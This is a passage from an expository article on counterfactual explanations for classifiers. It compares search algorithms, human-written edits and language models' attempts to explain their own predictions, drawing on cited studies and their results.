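In step 2, candidates with lower scores are fitter. A valid counterfactual's score is its distance from the original input, which GeCo scales to lie between 0 and 1. An invalid candidate's score is its distance plus 1, plus a penalty that shrinks as the model's output approaches the wanted class. Every valid candidate therefore ranks ahead of every invalid one.

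With the fifty-feature lender, GeCo's first round takes 1,000 queries, 20 of which change only the debt. If one of those 20 sets the debt to zero, GeCo already has a counterfactual at a distance of 2, just above the minimum of 1.96. Searching in a random direction would almost never find one that close.

An analyst can also give GeCo rules about which changes are feasible. A rule can keep gender fixed, let age only increase, or require that a higher degree add at least four years to a person's age. The analyst can also group features that depend on each other, such as postcode and city, so that GeCo uses only combinations found in the database. When a candidate counterfactual breaks a rule, GeCo usually repairs it instead of discarding it. For example, if the candidate adds a master's degree, GeCo also raises the age.

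Schleich and colleagues compared GeCo with several other systems on 5,000 cases each from a credit dataset and a census dataset, using a decision tree as the model. GeCo took less than 0.3 seconds per case on average, about a twentieth of the time the exact solver MACE needed. On the credit data, it changed an average of 1.27 features, compared with 3.39 for MACE. Its counterfactuals were also slightly closer on average than MACE's, which is possible because MACE's guarantee allows a small gap.

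With a neural network, GeCo was about 15 times slower than DiCE, but DiCE changed 5.3 features on average and its counterfactuals were 4.4 times as far from the original input as GeCo's.

GeCo examined between 15,000 and 63,000 candidates per explanation for tree-based models on four datasets. To check them quickly, it can simplify the model's code by computing in advance everything that depends on unchanged features. This requires access to the code, and Schleich and colleagues acknowledge that with this optimisation GeCo no longer treats the model as a black box.

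Other genetic algorithms start further from the original input and move towards it. CERTIFAI begins with a population of valid counterfactuals and tries to bring them closer, but this doesn't specify where the first ones come from. Its code wasn't public, so Schleich and colleagues wrote their own version and filled the starting population with real cases from the database. Their version took 5.6 times as long as GeCo, and its counterfactuals were further from the original input.

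Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, describe CoGS (Counterfactual Genetic Search) as a fairly standard genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of 1,000 candidates whose feature values are either random or copied from the original input. Crossover swaps values between two random parents. Mutation changes each feature with a probability of 1/d, where d is the number of features, so one feature changes on average. A numerical feature moves by at most an eighth of its range. For selection, CoGS pairs candidates at random and keeps the better of each pair, based on distance from the original input, the share of features changed and a penalty of 1 if the model doesn't return the wanted class. This requires only the model's labels, so CoGS works at the lowest level of access, but it makes on the order of 100,000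 queries over 100 generations.

### Starting from real cases

Someone who has a dataset of past cases can look up a counterfactual instead of searching for one. The simplest choice is the nearest unlike neighbour, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines as the closest training case with a different prediction. Google's What-If Tool works this way. A real case avoids impossible values such as 2.32 bedrooms or a negative debt, but it usually differs from the original input in more features than it needs to change the prediction. In Schleich and colleagues' credit experiment, their version of the What-If Tool's method changed 3.97 features on average, about three times as many as GeCo.

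*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) starts from the same neighbour but copies its values into the input only until the decision flips. The model must also have classified the neighbour correctly, which for a lender would mean an applicant whom the model approves and who did repay. Suppose the toy applicant's neighbour has an income of 38 and no debt. NICE tries each difference separately. An income of 38 with the old debt of 2 scores 2.8, while the old income of 30 with no debt scores 3. The second change scores better and flips the decision, so NICE returns "no debt". If the decision hadn't flipped, NICE would have kept that change and tried the remaining differences.

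This is close to SEDC, except that NICE replaces a value with the neighbour's instead of deleting it. Even if all fifty features differed, it would need at most 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 queries after finding the neighbour. The procedure always finds a valid counterfactual, because the last possible step turns the original input into the neighbour, which is itself valid. The version just described favours sparsity by picking the change that moves the score most. A second version divides that movement by the distance added, and a third favours changes that make the result look more like the training data.

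Brughmans and colleagues need the third version because a mixture of two real cases may be unrealistic. Copying "retired" from a 70-year-old neighbour into a 25-year-old's record could produce a record unlike any in the data. Only the unchanged neighbour is certain to be a real case, but a lender who shows it to an applicant reveals another customer's record.

The guarantee also assumes that every feature may change. When Schleich and colleagues fixed gender and let age only increase, among other rules, the two methods that relied on finding a suitable real case failed for 2.1% of the people in the census data. One was a 49-year-old who worked 16 hours a week. Nobody in the data with a high income satisfied all the rules for this person, yet GeCo found that a capital gain of $4,787 would flip the prediction. A dataset with few approved applicants, or few who resemble the person asking, limits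 the method in the same way, since the nearest approved case may be far away. (Methods such as FACE ask for still more from the data, namely a path through well-populated regions to the counterfactual.)

### How often the searches succeed

Virgolin and Fracaros compared CoGS with four other methods that need only the model's predictions: Growing Spheres, DiCE, LORE and Nelder–Mead. They used a version of DiCE that runs a genetic algorithm instead of the gradient method. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) generates inputs around the original one, fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions and reads rules off the tree, such as "if savings exceed 5,000, approve". Nelder–Mead, a classic gradient-free optimiser, keeps a small set of points (a triangle, if there are two features) and repeatedly replaces the worst of them with a better one nearby.

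They tested each method on five datasets with two kinds of model. They set no rules about which changes are feasible, because only CoGS and DiCE support such rules. Each method had five attempts per case, except LORE, which had three. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found a valid counterfactual, first for a random forest and then for a neural network.

| Method | Credit risk | Income | House prices | Productivity | Reoffending |
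|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| DiCE (genetic) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Growing Spheres | 46 / 87 | 89 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 86 / 51 | 30 / 49 |
| LORE | 56 / 52 | 20 / 28 | 68 / 68 | 24 / 76 | 60 / 84 |
| Nelder–Mead | 8 / 14 | 5 / 11 | 4 / 9 | 3 / 11 | 14 / 51 |

The two genetic algorithms always found a counterfactual. Growing Spheres also did so every time on the house-price dataset, where only one of the 13 features is categorical. It can handle only numbers, so on the other datasets Virgolin and Fracaros coded categories as whole numbers and rounded the results after the search. Rounding can undo the change in prediction that the search had found.

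LORE's rules come from a decision tree that approximates the model, so where the tree is wrong about the model, following a rule may not change the prediction. Virgolin and Fracaros gave LORE a smaller budget and only 25 cases per dataset because it was so slow, which makes its percentages rough.

Nelder–Mead found counterfactuals about as good as CoGS's when it found any, but it failed when the boundary was further away. This is probably because the measure it minimised gets worse with every step away from the original input until a point crosses the boundary. CoGS minimises the same measure, but its first population is spread over the whole range of each feature, so some members are probably already across the boundary.

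CoGS usually found closer and sparser counterfactuals than Growing Spheres, LORE and DiCE, and DiCE's were substantially further away. These comparisons somewhat favour CoGS because Virgolin and Fracaros designed it and judged every method by the measure it minimises. Growing Spheres instead searches for the smallest Euclidean distance, and one of the two DiCE configurations used its own default weights. The success rates are more convincing because they depend only on whether the prediction flips. Neither result shows how close any method came to the true minimum, because all of them are heuristics.

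Most of these searches make random choices, and keeping only the best of five runs hides how much the answer varies between runs. A genetic algorithm may give the same applicant different advice on a second run. SEDC and NICE choose randomly only when candidates tie, so they otherwise return the same answer as long as the model and data stay the same.

The table below sets these searches against the optimisation-based methods.

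| | Perturbation-based search | Optimisation-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Labels for Growing Spheres and CoGS; scores for SEDC and NICE. NICE and GeCo also need a dataset. | Gradients for Wachter's method and DiCE; the complete model for exact solvers such as MACE. |
| Number of queries | Under 200 for SEDC on 34 features with a linear model; tens of thousands for GeCo; possibly millions for Growing Spheres. | One gradient per step, with up to 5,000 steps in DiCE. A solver works on the model's formula instead, which can take hours. |
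| Feature types | Numbers and categories for GeCo, CoGS and NICE; only numbers for Growing Spheres and Nelder–Mead. | Gradient methods need a workaround for categories; solvers handle both. |
| Guarantees | A query confirms validity, but nothing shows that the answer is the nearest. SEDC finds the smallest set for linear models, and NICE always finds something if every feature may change. | Gradient methods guarantee neither validity nor the minimum distance. Solvers guarantee both, or prove that no counterfactual exists. |
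| Repeatability | SEDC and NICE repeat their answers; genetic algorithms and Growing Spheres may not. | Gradient methods vary with their random starts. A solver always reaches the same minimum distance, though several counterfactuals may share it. |

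## What do people produce when they edit the input themselves?

People can carry out a perturbation-based search by hand, tell a search algorithm which changes to consider, or write the changed input themselves without querying the model. In the first two cases, the model's output determines whether a change has worked. In the third, the person has to judge by other means when to stop.

### Trying changes by hand

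*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes Google software that lets a user change any value in a case, run the model again and compare the scores. The software treats the model as a black box and requires very little code.

One example uses a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The network gave a person with a capital gain of $3,411 a score of 0.336 for high income. Raising the gain to $20,000 lifted the score to 0.991, so a single query produced a valid counterfactual. The tool's automatic lookup of the nearest unlike neighbour instead returned someone slightly younger who worked longer hours and had no capital gain.

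A plot of the score against capital gain shows why the two answers change the gain in opposite directions. The network had learned that a small gain indicates a low income and a large gain a high one, while zero, the value for about 90% of people in the data, need not indicate either. People who edit the input by hand test only the changes they think of, and few would think of lowering the capital gain to get a prediction of higher income.

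But a person may also notice when a change has no effect. A researcher at a large technology company edited cases one value at a time and plotted the effect of each feature. One feature that should have mattered a great deal made no difference to any case, because an unnoticed bug had kept it from reaching the model in production. A counterfactual search would probably have missed this, because it reports only changes that flip the output.

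### Steering an automatic search

Probing by hand is slow when the output flips only after several changes made together. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) uses an integer program to find those changes, as Ustun and colleagues did, but lets the loan applicant adjust the search. Applicants can rate how hard each feature would be to change, set an acceptable range for it and limit how many features the plan changes. The model must be a generalised additive model, which adds up separate contributions from single features and some pairs of features.

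In the integer program for the toy applicant, each extra thousand of income cost 1 and each thousand of debt repaid cost 4, so the cheapest plan was to clear the debt for 8. Suppose she says that repaying debt is very hard, and the program doubles the cost of repayment. Clearing the debt now costs 16, earning 5 thousand more and repaying 1 thousand costs 13, and earning 10 thousand more still costs 10, so the program recommends an income of 40 thousand. Her answer changed which plan is cheapest, but the model is the same and all three plans are still valid.

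In a study of 41 crowdworkers considering a hypothetical loan, participants favoured plans tailored to their preferences over generic ones, though nobody had to carry out a plan. Some also found counterintuitive patterns in the model, which often puzzled them.

Many methods assume that people can express their preferences as numbers, which people find hard. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, built a guided interface instead. An algorithm proposes changes, users rate how achievable each one is on a five-point scale, and the algorithm updates its estimate of which changes they find difficult. Twelve people playing fictional borrowers tried both this and a freer interface modelled on GAM Coach. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with so few people. Participants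 liked being free to alter the input but made little use of that freedom. Several found the freer interface more exciting, while one said it took too long and confused her.

People's choices between alternatives may be a better guide to their preferences than the numbers they state. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes asking people to choose between pairs of counterfactuals to learn how much weight each person gives to each feature. A measure using these weights predicted which counterfactual a user would prefer with 84% accuracy, much higher than plain proximity achieved.

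### When the true label and the model's output come apart

A person who edits an input without querying the model can't tell when the model's output changes. They usually stop when the correct answer, called the true label, has changed, for example when any reader would agree that a favourable film review has become unfavourable. An algorithm stops when the model's output changes, whatever the true label is.

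A toy classifier might add up a weight for each word in a review and call the review positive if the total is above zero. "Gripping" counts 1, "tedious" −1, "romantic" 2, "horror" −2, and all other words 0. The weights for "romantic" and "horror" exaggerate a real effect. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) found that simple classifiers trained on film reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism.

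| Review | True label | Score | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping romantic film (original) | Positive | 3 | Positive |
| A gripping horror film | Positive | −1 | Negative |
| A tedious romantic film | Negative | 1 | Positive |
| A tedious horror film | Negative | −3 | Negative |

Suppose the original review is "A gripping romantic film", and a search is allowed to replace "gripping" with "tedious" and "romantic" with "horror". The search returns "A gripping horror film" because that is the only single swap that flips the model's output. A person asked to make the review negative with as little change as possible writes "A tedious romantic film".

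The search's edit is a valid counterfactual because the model would have called the review negative if the film had been a horror film. The edited review still praises the film, so the edit also shows that the model relies on a word that shouldn't matter.

The person's edit is not a valid counterfactual, because the output is still "positive". It can't explain the original output, but it does show that the model makes a mistake when the opinion in a review changes and the genre stays the same. It doesn't show that the genre causes the mistake. If the output had been "negative", the edit would have shown only that the model classifies both reviews correctly, possibly for a bad reason.

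To recognise either fault, a person must be able to tell the true label from the input. Most people can do this for a short review, but no one can tell from an income of 40 and a debt of 2 whether an applicant would repay a loan. This is probably why researchers have collected human-written edits mainly for text and images.

### Students against four algorithms

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) had people and algorithms correct the same mistakes by a neural network. The network recognised 98.93% of the handwritten digits in a test set and got 107 wrong. The researchers picked 50 of these at random and had 42 computer science students edit all of them. The students saw, for example, a 5 that the network had labelled as a 3, along with both labels, and had to change the image "to help the program correctly label" it. The researchers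 told half the students to make the smallest possible changes. The editing tool had buttons to draw, erase and start again, but Delaney and colleagues mention no button for checking how the network would label the edited image.

In a separate pilot, five people edited 30 misclassified doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas, without the instruction to change as little as possible. The two studies produced 2,250 edits. Delaney and colleagues averaged all the edits of each original to get one human image to compare with each algorithm's.

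The four algorithms start from the original image. Min-Edit is Wachter's method. CEM adds a penalty for images unlike the training data, and VLK also pulls the image towards typical members of the wanted class. Revise searches the latent space of a generative model, which is the compressed representation from which the model produces images.

Delaney and colleagues compared the results on these measures:

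- Distance is either the sum of all the changes in pixel values (L1) or the Euclidean distance (L2).
- Mean confidence comes from running the network many times with random neurons switched off and averaging the probability it gives to the wanted class. The spread is the standard deviation across these runs.
- IM1 uses two autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. One has seen only the wanted class and the other only the class the network first chose. IM1 divides the first one's error by the second one's, so a lower value means that the image looks more like the wanted class.
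- 10-LOF compares how densely other images surround the edited image with how densely they surround its neighbours. A higher value means a more typical image.
- Substitutability tests whether the edited images could stand in for real ones. They become the only training examples for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which then labels the real test images. For digits, a score of 100% would match the 75.57% accuracy that 50 well-chosen real digits achieve.
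- Grad-Cos measures similarity to prototypes, real images selected to represent the wanted class. It is high when training on the edited image would push the network's weights in the same direction as training on the prototype.

The table gives five of these results, first for digits and then for doodles.

| | People | Min-Edit | CEM | VLK | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence (higher is better) | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
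| Spread (lower is better) | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 |
| 10-LOF (higher is better) | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Substitutability, % (higher is better) | 50.05 / 55.98 | 42.72 / 41.29 | 43.17 / 41.46 | 49.25 / 45.85 | 45.76 / 49.42 |

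On the digits, people changed the images significantly more than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK did, by both L1 and L2 distance. Revise changed them more than people did by L1 and about as much by L2. Students told to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still more than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK. Human edits were the most similar to the prototypes on both datasets.

The network mistook a doodle of a helicopter with no clear rotor for a mushroom. People drew the blades, whereas three of the algorithms changed a few pixels in ways that are hard to see, and Revise found no counterfactual. The network also mistook a doodle of an unfinished pizza for a mushroom, and people completed the drawing.

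Delaney and colleagues conclude that when people explain counterfactually, they make larger, meaningful edits rather than minimal ones, bringing the image closer to a typical member of the wanted class. This describes what these participants drew, but the study's design limits how far it applies to explanation in general.

Confidence differs partly because the algorithms and the students stop at different points. Wachter's method ends up close to the decision boundary unless someone sets a more demanding target. The students couldn't see the boundary and faced no penalty for drawing an unmistakable 5. A fairer test would set the algorithms' target to the confidence people reached and then compare distances.

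The task also encouraged participants to produce typical images. They knew the true class and had to help the program get it right, so they turned a poor 5 into a better 5, not into a 3. People might well edit differently if they had to explain to someone else what had misled the network. Drawing a complete rotor shows what a helicopter should look like, but it doesn't isolate the part of the drawing that the network's decision depended on.

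The average of several edits can't be further from the original than those edits are on average, so averaging can't explain why people seem to make larger changes. If anything, it makes the difference look smaller. But averaging may also make the human images look more typical, because strokes that many people drew remain visible while one person's slips fade.

The realism measures don't all favour people, either. On 10-LOF, Revise did much better than people for both datasets, and VLK did slightly better. On the doodles, Revise also had the best IM1 and the smallest spread in confidence, but the small spread is unimpressive because the mean confidence was only 0.16. With five classes, the winning class must have a probability of at least 0.2, so the network with neurons switched off must have rejected some of Revise's doodles. Revise also produced nothing for many doodles, and Delaney and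 colleagues caution that its distance results cover only the ones where it succeeded.

The results for doodles rest on just five people. And although Delaney and colleagues write that people "prefer" counterfactuals based on prototypes, their participants only drew images and never chose between explanations. (Other experiments have asked people to rate machine-made counterfactuals.)

### Edited texts for training classifiers

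Researchers in language processing had already collected thousands of human edits to improve classifiers, whereas Delaney and colleagues wanted to compare explanations. Kaushik and colleagues called their approach counterfactually augmented data. They asked crowdworkers to edit 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

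Some workers replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing" or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, or wrote that a fantastic underground world was only "supposed to be" fantastic. Two workers edited each review, often in different places. Their edits overlapped by 42% for reviews of up to 50 words or punctuation marks and by 16% for the longest reviews, so even people following the same instructions don't produce a single smallest edit.

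Workers had no reason to change the genre, so "horror" usually stayed in both the positive and the negative version of a review. A classifier trained on both versions therefore learns little from the word.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 1,700 original reviews. It labelled 80% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51% of the edited ones, no better than guessing. After training on the edited reviews alone, it labelled 91% of the edited test reviews correctly and 58% of the originals. Training on both sets gave 87% on the edited reviews and 84% on the originals. The accuracy of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, fell only from 87% on the originals to 82% on the edited reviews.

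Training on the edits also helped with other kinds of text. On Amazon product reviews, BERT reached 85% accuracy after training on 3,400 original and edited film reviews, compared with 80% after training on 3,400 originals. The mixed set also gave higher accuracy in most of the other comparisons, which included tweets and Yelp reviews.

Later results were less encouraging, especially in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared training on 8,300 examples that included Kaushik and colleagues' edits with training on 8,300 ordinary ones. The edits gave no advantage on sentences from other sources and made the model worse on a negation test. The edited set also had only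 about 70% as many distinct short phrases, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. If a picture caption describes two children eating pizza, an editor can make the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" contradict it by changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors change only verbs, a model trained on their edits learns to rely on verbs and may fail to use numbers.

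They prove a version of this for a simple linear model with several genuine cues to the label. Under their assumptions, if the edited cues carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal, editing only those cues leads to more error than making no edits. In an experiment with 1,400 training examples, a model trained on edits that only insert words scored 79% on edits of the same kind but 68% on edits that replace words. A model trained on ordinary examples scored 75% on both.

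With the same number of examples, more varied edits improved results on unfamiliar text. On the inference data, edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and they did not help RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT. The editing also made sentences with words such as "not" even more likely to be contradictions, and accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on a test designed to catch models that rely on this pattern.

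*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) found that adding human edits to the training data gave the best results for detecting hate speech in unfamiliar datasets, ahead of edits from three language models. But *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger, looser changes to film reviews, and in some settings these machine-written versions worked better than minimal human edits. The variety of the edits seems to matter more for training than how small they are.

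### Edited texts for testing classifiers

The case for human edits is stronger when researchers use them to test models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to test examples, usually changing the true label. The edited versions of an example form its contrast set. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every edited version right, so it can't pass by relying on something they all share.

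For each of ten datasets, researchers who knew the data well wrote the edits, usually taking one to three minutes per edit. They deliberately worked without a model, because edits chosen to fool one model would reflect that model's quirks. A counterfactual search, by contrast, adapts every step to the model.

On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder. On a reading test that requires arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. People's scores also fell by 1.2 to 6.8 points on the other three datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested people, but the models' scores fell further on all three.

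Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because an adversarial change flips the model's output but not the true label. In the toy example, "A gripping horror film" is adversarial in this sense, while "A tedious romantic film" belongs in a contrast set. They also point out that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong, but not that it is right, since nobody can write every possible edit.

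All of this depends on the true label having changed as intended, and editors sometimes get that wrong. Kaushik and colleagues read every edited film review and rejected about 2%. For the inference data, they paid other workers to check each pair of sentences and discarded about 9%. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses crowd-written edits of restaurant reviews that five other workers had labelled. In 89 of the 529 pairs it examines (17%), most of those workers thought the edit hadn't changed the label it was meant to change. The sample deliberately includes extra failures, so this figure overstates how common they are. Querying the model can't catch such an error, so another person has to read the edit. That adds to the cost of writing it, which was about five minutes of work and $0.65 for each of Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews.

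## Can a language model write the edit?

A language model can rewrite a film review in seconds, which makes it an obvious substitute for a crowdworker. It may edit inputs for another classifier, whose output then shows which edits changed its prediction. Or it may have made the prediction itself, and a user asks it how the input would have had to differ for its answer to change. The model has to predict its own behaviour only in the second case.

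### Editing for another classifier

Polyjuice and MiCE, both from 2021, are early examples of the first role. Polyjuice is a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on existing collections of counterfactual edits. The user supplies a sentence, optionally with blanks to fill, and a control code such as "negation", and Polyjuice writes a changed sentence. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the classifier plays no part in the writing. The user applies it only afterwards, to select the edits that change its output most. From "A gripping romantic film", Polyjuice might write both "A tedious romantic film" and "A gripping horror film", and filtering with the toy review classifier would keep only the second. *TIGTEC* (2023) notes that Polyjuice also needs counterfactual examples to train on, which many classification tasks lack.

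MiCE uses the classifier earlier. According to *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), it fine-tunes the language model T5 on texts and their labels, then gives T5 a text with some words masked, together with the opposite label. T5 fills the gaps to suit that label. A binary search finds how much of the text to mask, and a beam search keeps the several edits that changed the output with the highest confidence. Both systems are perturbation-based searches in which a language model proposes the changes.

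Current work applies the same division of labour to much larger models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system in which one language model investigates another. The investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the other model's responses, then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

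In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the investigator's written explanation as ground truth, because it may be partly wrong or miss a cause. A poor investigator wastes queries on uninformative edits, but it can't make an invalid edit look valid, because the measured effect of an edit doesn't depend on the investigator's judgement.

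### Why the check needs a fresh context

When a language model explains its own prediction, it usually classifies an input, edits the input so that its answer would change, and then classifies the edited version. The last step has to take place in a new conversation that contains neither the original answer nor the request for an edit.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, give an example from school mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets and brownies weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it raised the first helping of jelly beans from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and in a fresh context the model answered 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

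Leaving the earlier conversation in place can hide such failures. On these mathematics problems, none of the edits by a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters (adjustable weights) were valid in a fresh context, but 86% appeared valid when the conversation was kept. For Llama 3.3 70B on income predictions, the figures were 67% and 99%. The conversation contains the target answer, so the model can probably repeat it. But repetition can't explain every difference, because keeping the conversation sometimes lowered validity, for example from 92% to 54% when a DeepSeek-R1 model edited film reviews. The fresh context is the relevant test in either case, since an applicant who changes her circumstances and reapplies is assessed as a new case.

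Even in a fresh context, a language model can return different outputs for identical inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore cautions researchers against treating a single run as definitive evidence. CHIVE deals with this by sampling 30 responses to each prompt. Others set the model's temperature to 0, so it always picks the most probable next word.

### Measuring edits against the true minimum

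A valid edit may still be far larger than necessary, but nobody can search every possible rewording of a text for the smallest one that works. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses tables small enough to search completely. Its income dataset has 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. A second dataset has 1,600 houses that differ in area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and a third has 1,936 patients who differ in age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

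Mayne and colleagues described each case in words and prompted the language model to make one of two predictions, such as an income above or below $50,000. Together, these predictions map the model's whole decision boundary. The true nearest counterfactual is then the nearest case with the other prediction, which can simply be looked up. The edits only have to match the model's own predictions, so it doesn't matter whether those predictions are right about real people.

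The distance function averages the changes to all features, each measured as a share of that feature's range, so it runs from 0 to 1. Excess distance is the distance to the model's edit minus the distance to the nearest counterfactual. Suppose incomes at the toy lender run from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 10. The nearest counterfactual is an income of 40, at a distance of 0.05. An income of 100 with no debt is also valid, but its distance is 0.45, so its excess distance is 0.40.

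Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, from Gemma 2 27B to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They first asked each model for any edit that would change its answer, then separately for the smallest such edit. The table gives averages over the seven models for each request.

| Dataset | Valid edits, % | Excess distance of valid edits | Edits that were exactly the nearest, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97 / 36 | 0.13 / 0.02 | 8.5 / 18.1 |
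| House prices | 96 / 20 | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.0 / 12.4 |
| Heart disease | 98 / 27 | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.1 / 14.4 |

On the income data, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30% when the prompt asked for the smallest edit. Across all three datasets, exact matches rose from 2.89% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any single dataset.

Without that request, the models made larger changes than necessary. All of o3's edits were valid, but when it had to turn a house into one worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. On the heart-disease data, it chose the most extreme case in 34% of its edits. Choosing the largest house shows that the model predicts a high price for a mansion, but it gives almost no information about where the boundary lies.

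With the request, the models' edits were usually too small to change the prediction, and o3's validity fell to between 32% and 50%. This is the more harmful failure for anyone who relies on the edit. It is like wrongly telling the toy applicant that an income of 39 would be enough. The edits that worked were very close to the minimum, and just over half were exactly at it. This is partly because a small edit can work only if the original input was already near the boundary.

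### What causes the trade-off?

Mayne and colleagues tested several possible causes, mostly on one model at a time. Rewording the request for an edit in 20 ways and measuring distance differently both made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the temperature to 1 did not remove the trade-off for any of the models. To check whether the boundary shifts with the wording of the question, which would also change the nearest counterfactual, they reworded the income question in 50 ways. Of Llama's invalid edits, 91.4% stayed invalid under every wording.

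The models might also have failed because they couldn't calculate the distances. Mayne and colleagues gave them a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was nearest. The non-reasoning models chose correctly in 58% to 72% of trials, and the reasoning models in 98% to 100%. Poor arithmetic may therefore limit the weaker models, but o3 chose correctly every time and still failed at the main task.

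That leaves self-prediction, the model's ability to predict its own answer to an edited case. Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt at this in 30 samples of written reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general. They then told the model to propose at least five edits, predict its own answer to each and adjust. Many of its predictions were wrong. Validity on the house-price data rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

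This makes poor self-prediction the best candidate explanation, though the evidence comes from one model and from written reasoning that may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A user can avoid the problem by testing each proposed edit in a fresh context and asking for another if it fails. The language model then only has to propose edits, as in CHIVE.

### Do larger models do better?

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. But Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that performance was strongly related to model size. They tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and six Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The models edited film reviews to flip their own verdict. They were also given pairs of sentences and edited the first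 to change their own answer about whether the second followed from it.

Kalyvas and colleagues measured the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the model's own label. With two classes, this is the same as validity. They call it faithfulness, a term that more broadly means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Averaged over three prompts, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. On sentence pairs, it rose from 51% for the smallest Qwen model to 94% for the largest. In a regression over all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

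The gain from using larger models levels off, however. With the plain prompt, Llama's flip rate on film reviews was 44% at 3 billion parameters, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. Most of the improvement in both families came below 14 billion parameters, and the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that, in fresh contexts, the larger of two Llama models had higher validity on all six datasets, but the larger of two Mistral models did so on only two.

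The tasks also require different kinds of knowledge. A model can flip its verdict on a film review by replacing praise with criticism, which takes a good command of English but little knowledge of itself. General knowledge about houses, however, is not enough to find the exact floor area at which a particular model's prediction switches.

The text experiments also cannot detect overshooting the way the complete tables can. In a sample prompt from Kalyvas and colleagues, a "dull, predictable" film that "failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That edit stays fairly close to the original sentence, but changing one word might have been enough. The high flip rates in these experiments are therefore best compared with the near-perfect validity that Mayne and colleagues found before they asked for the smallest edit. Up to a moderate size, larger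 models are better at finding an edit that works, but there is little evidence that they are better at finding the nearest one.

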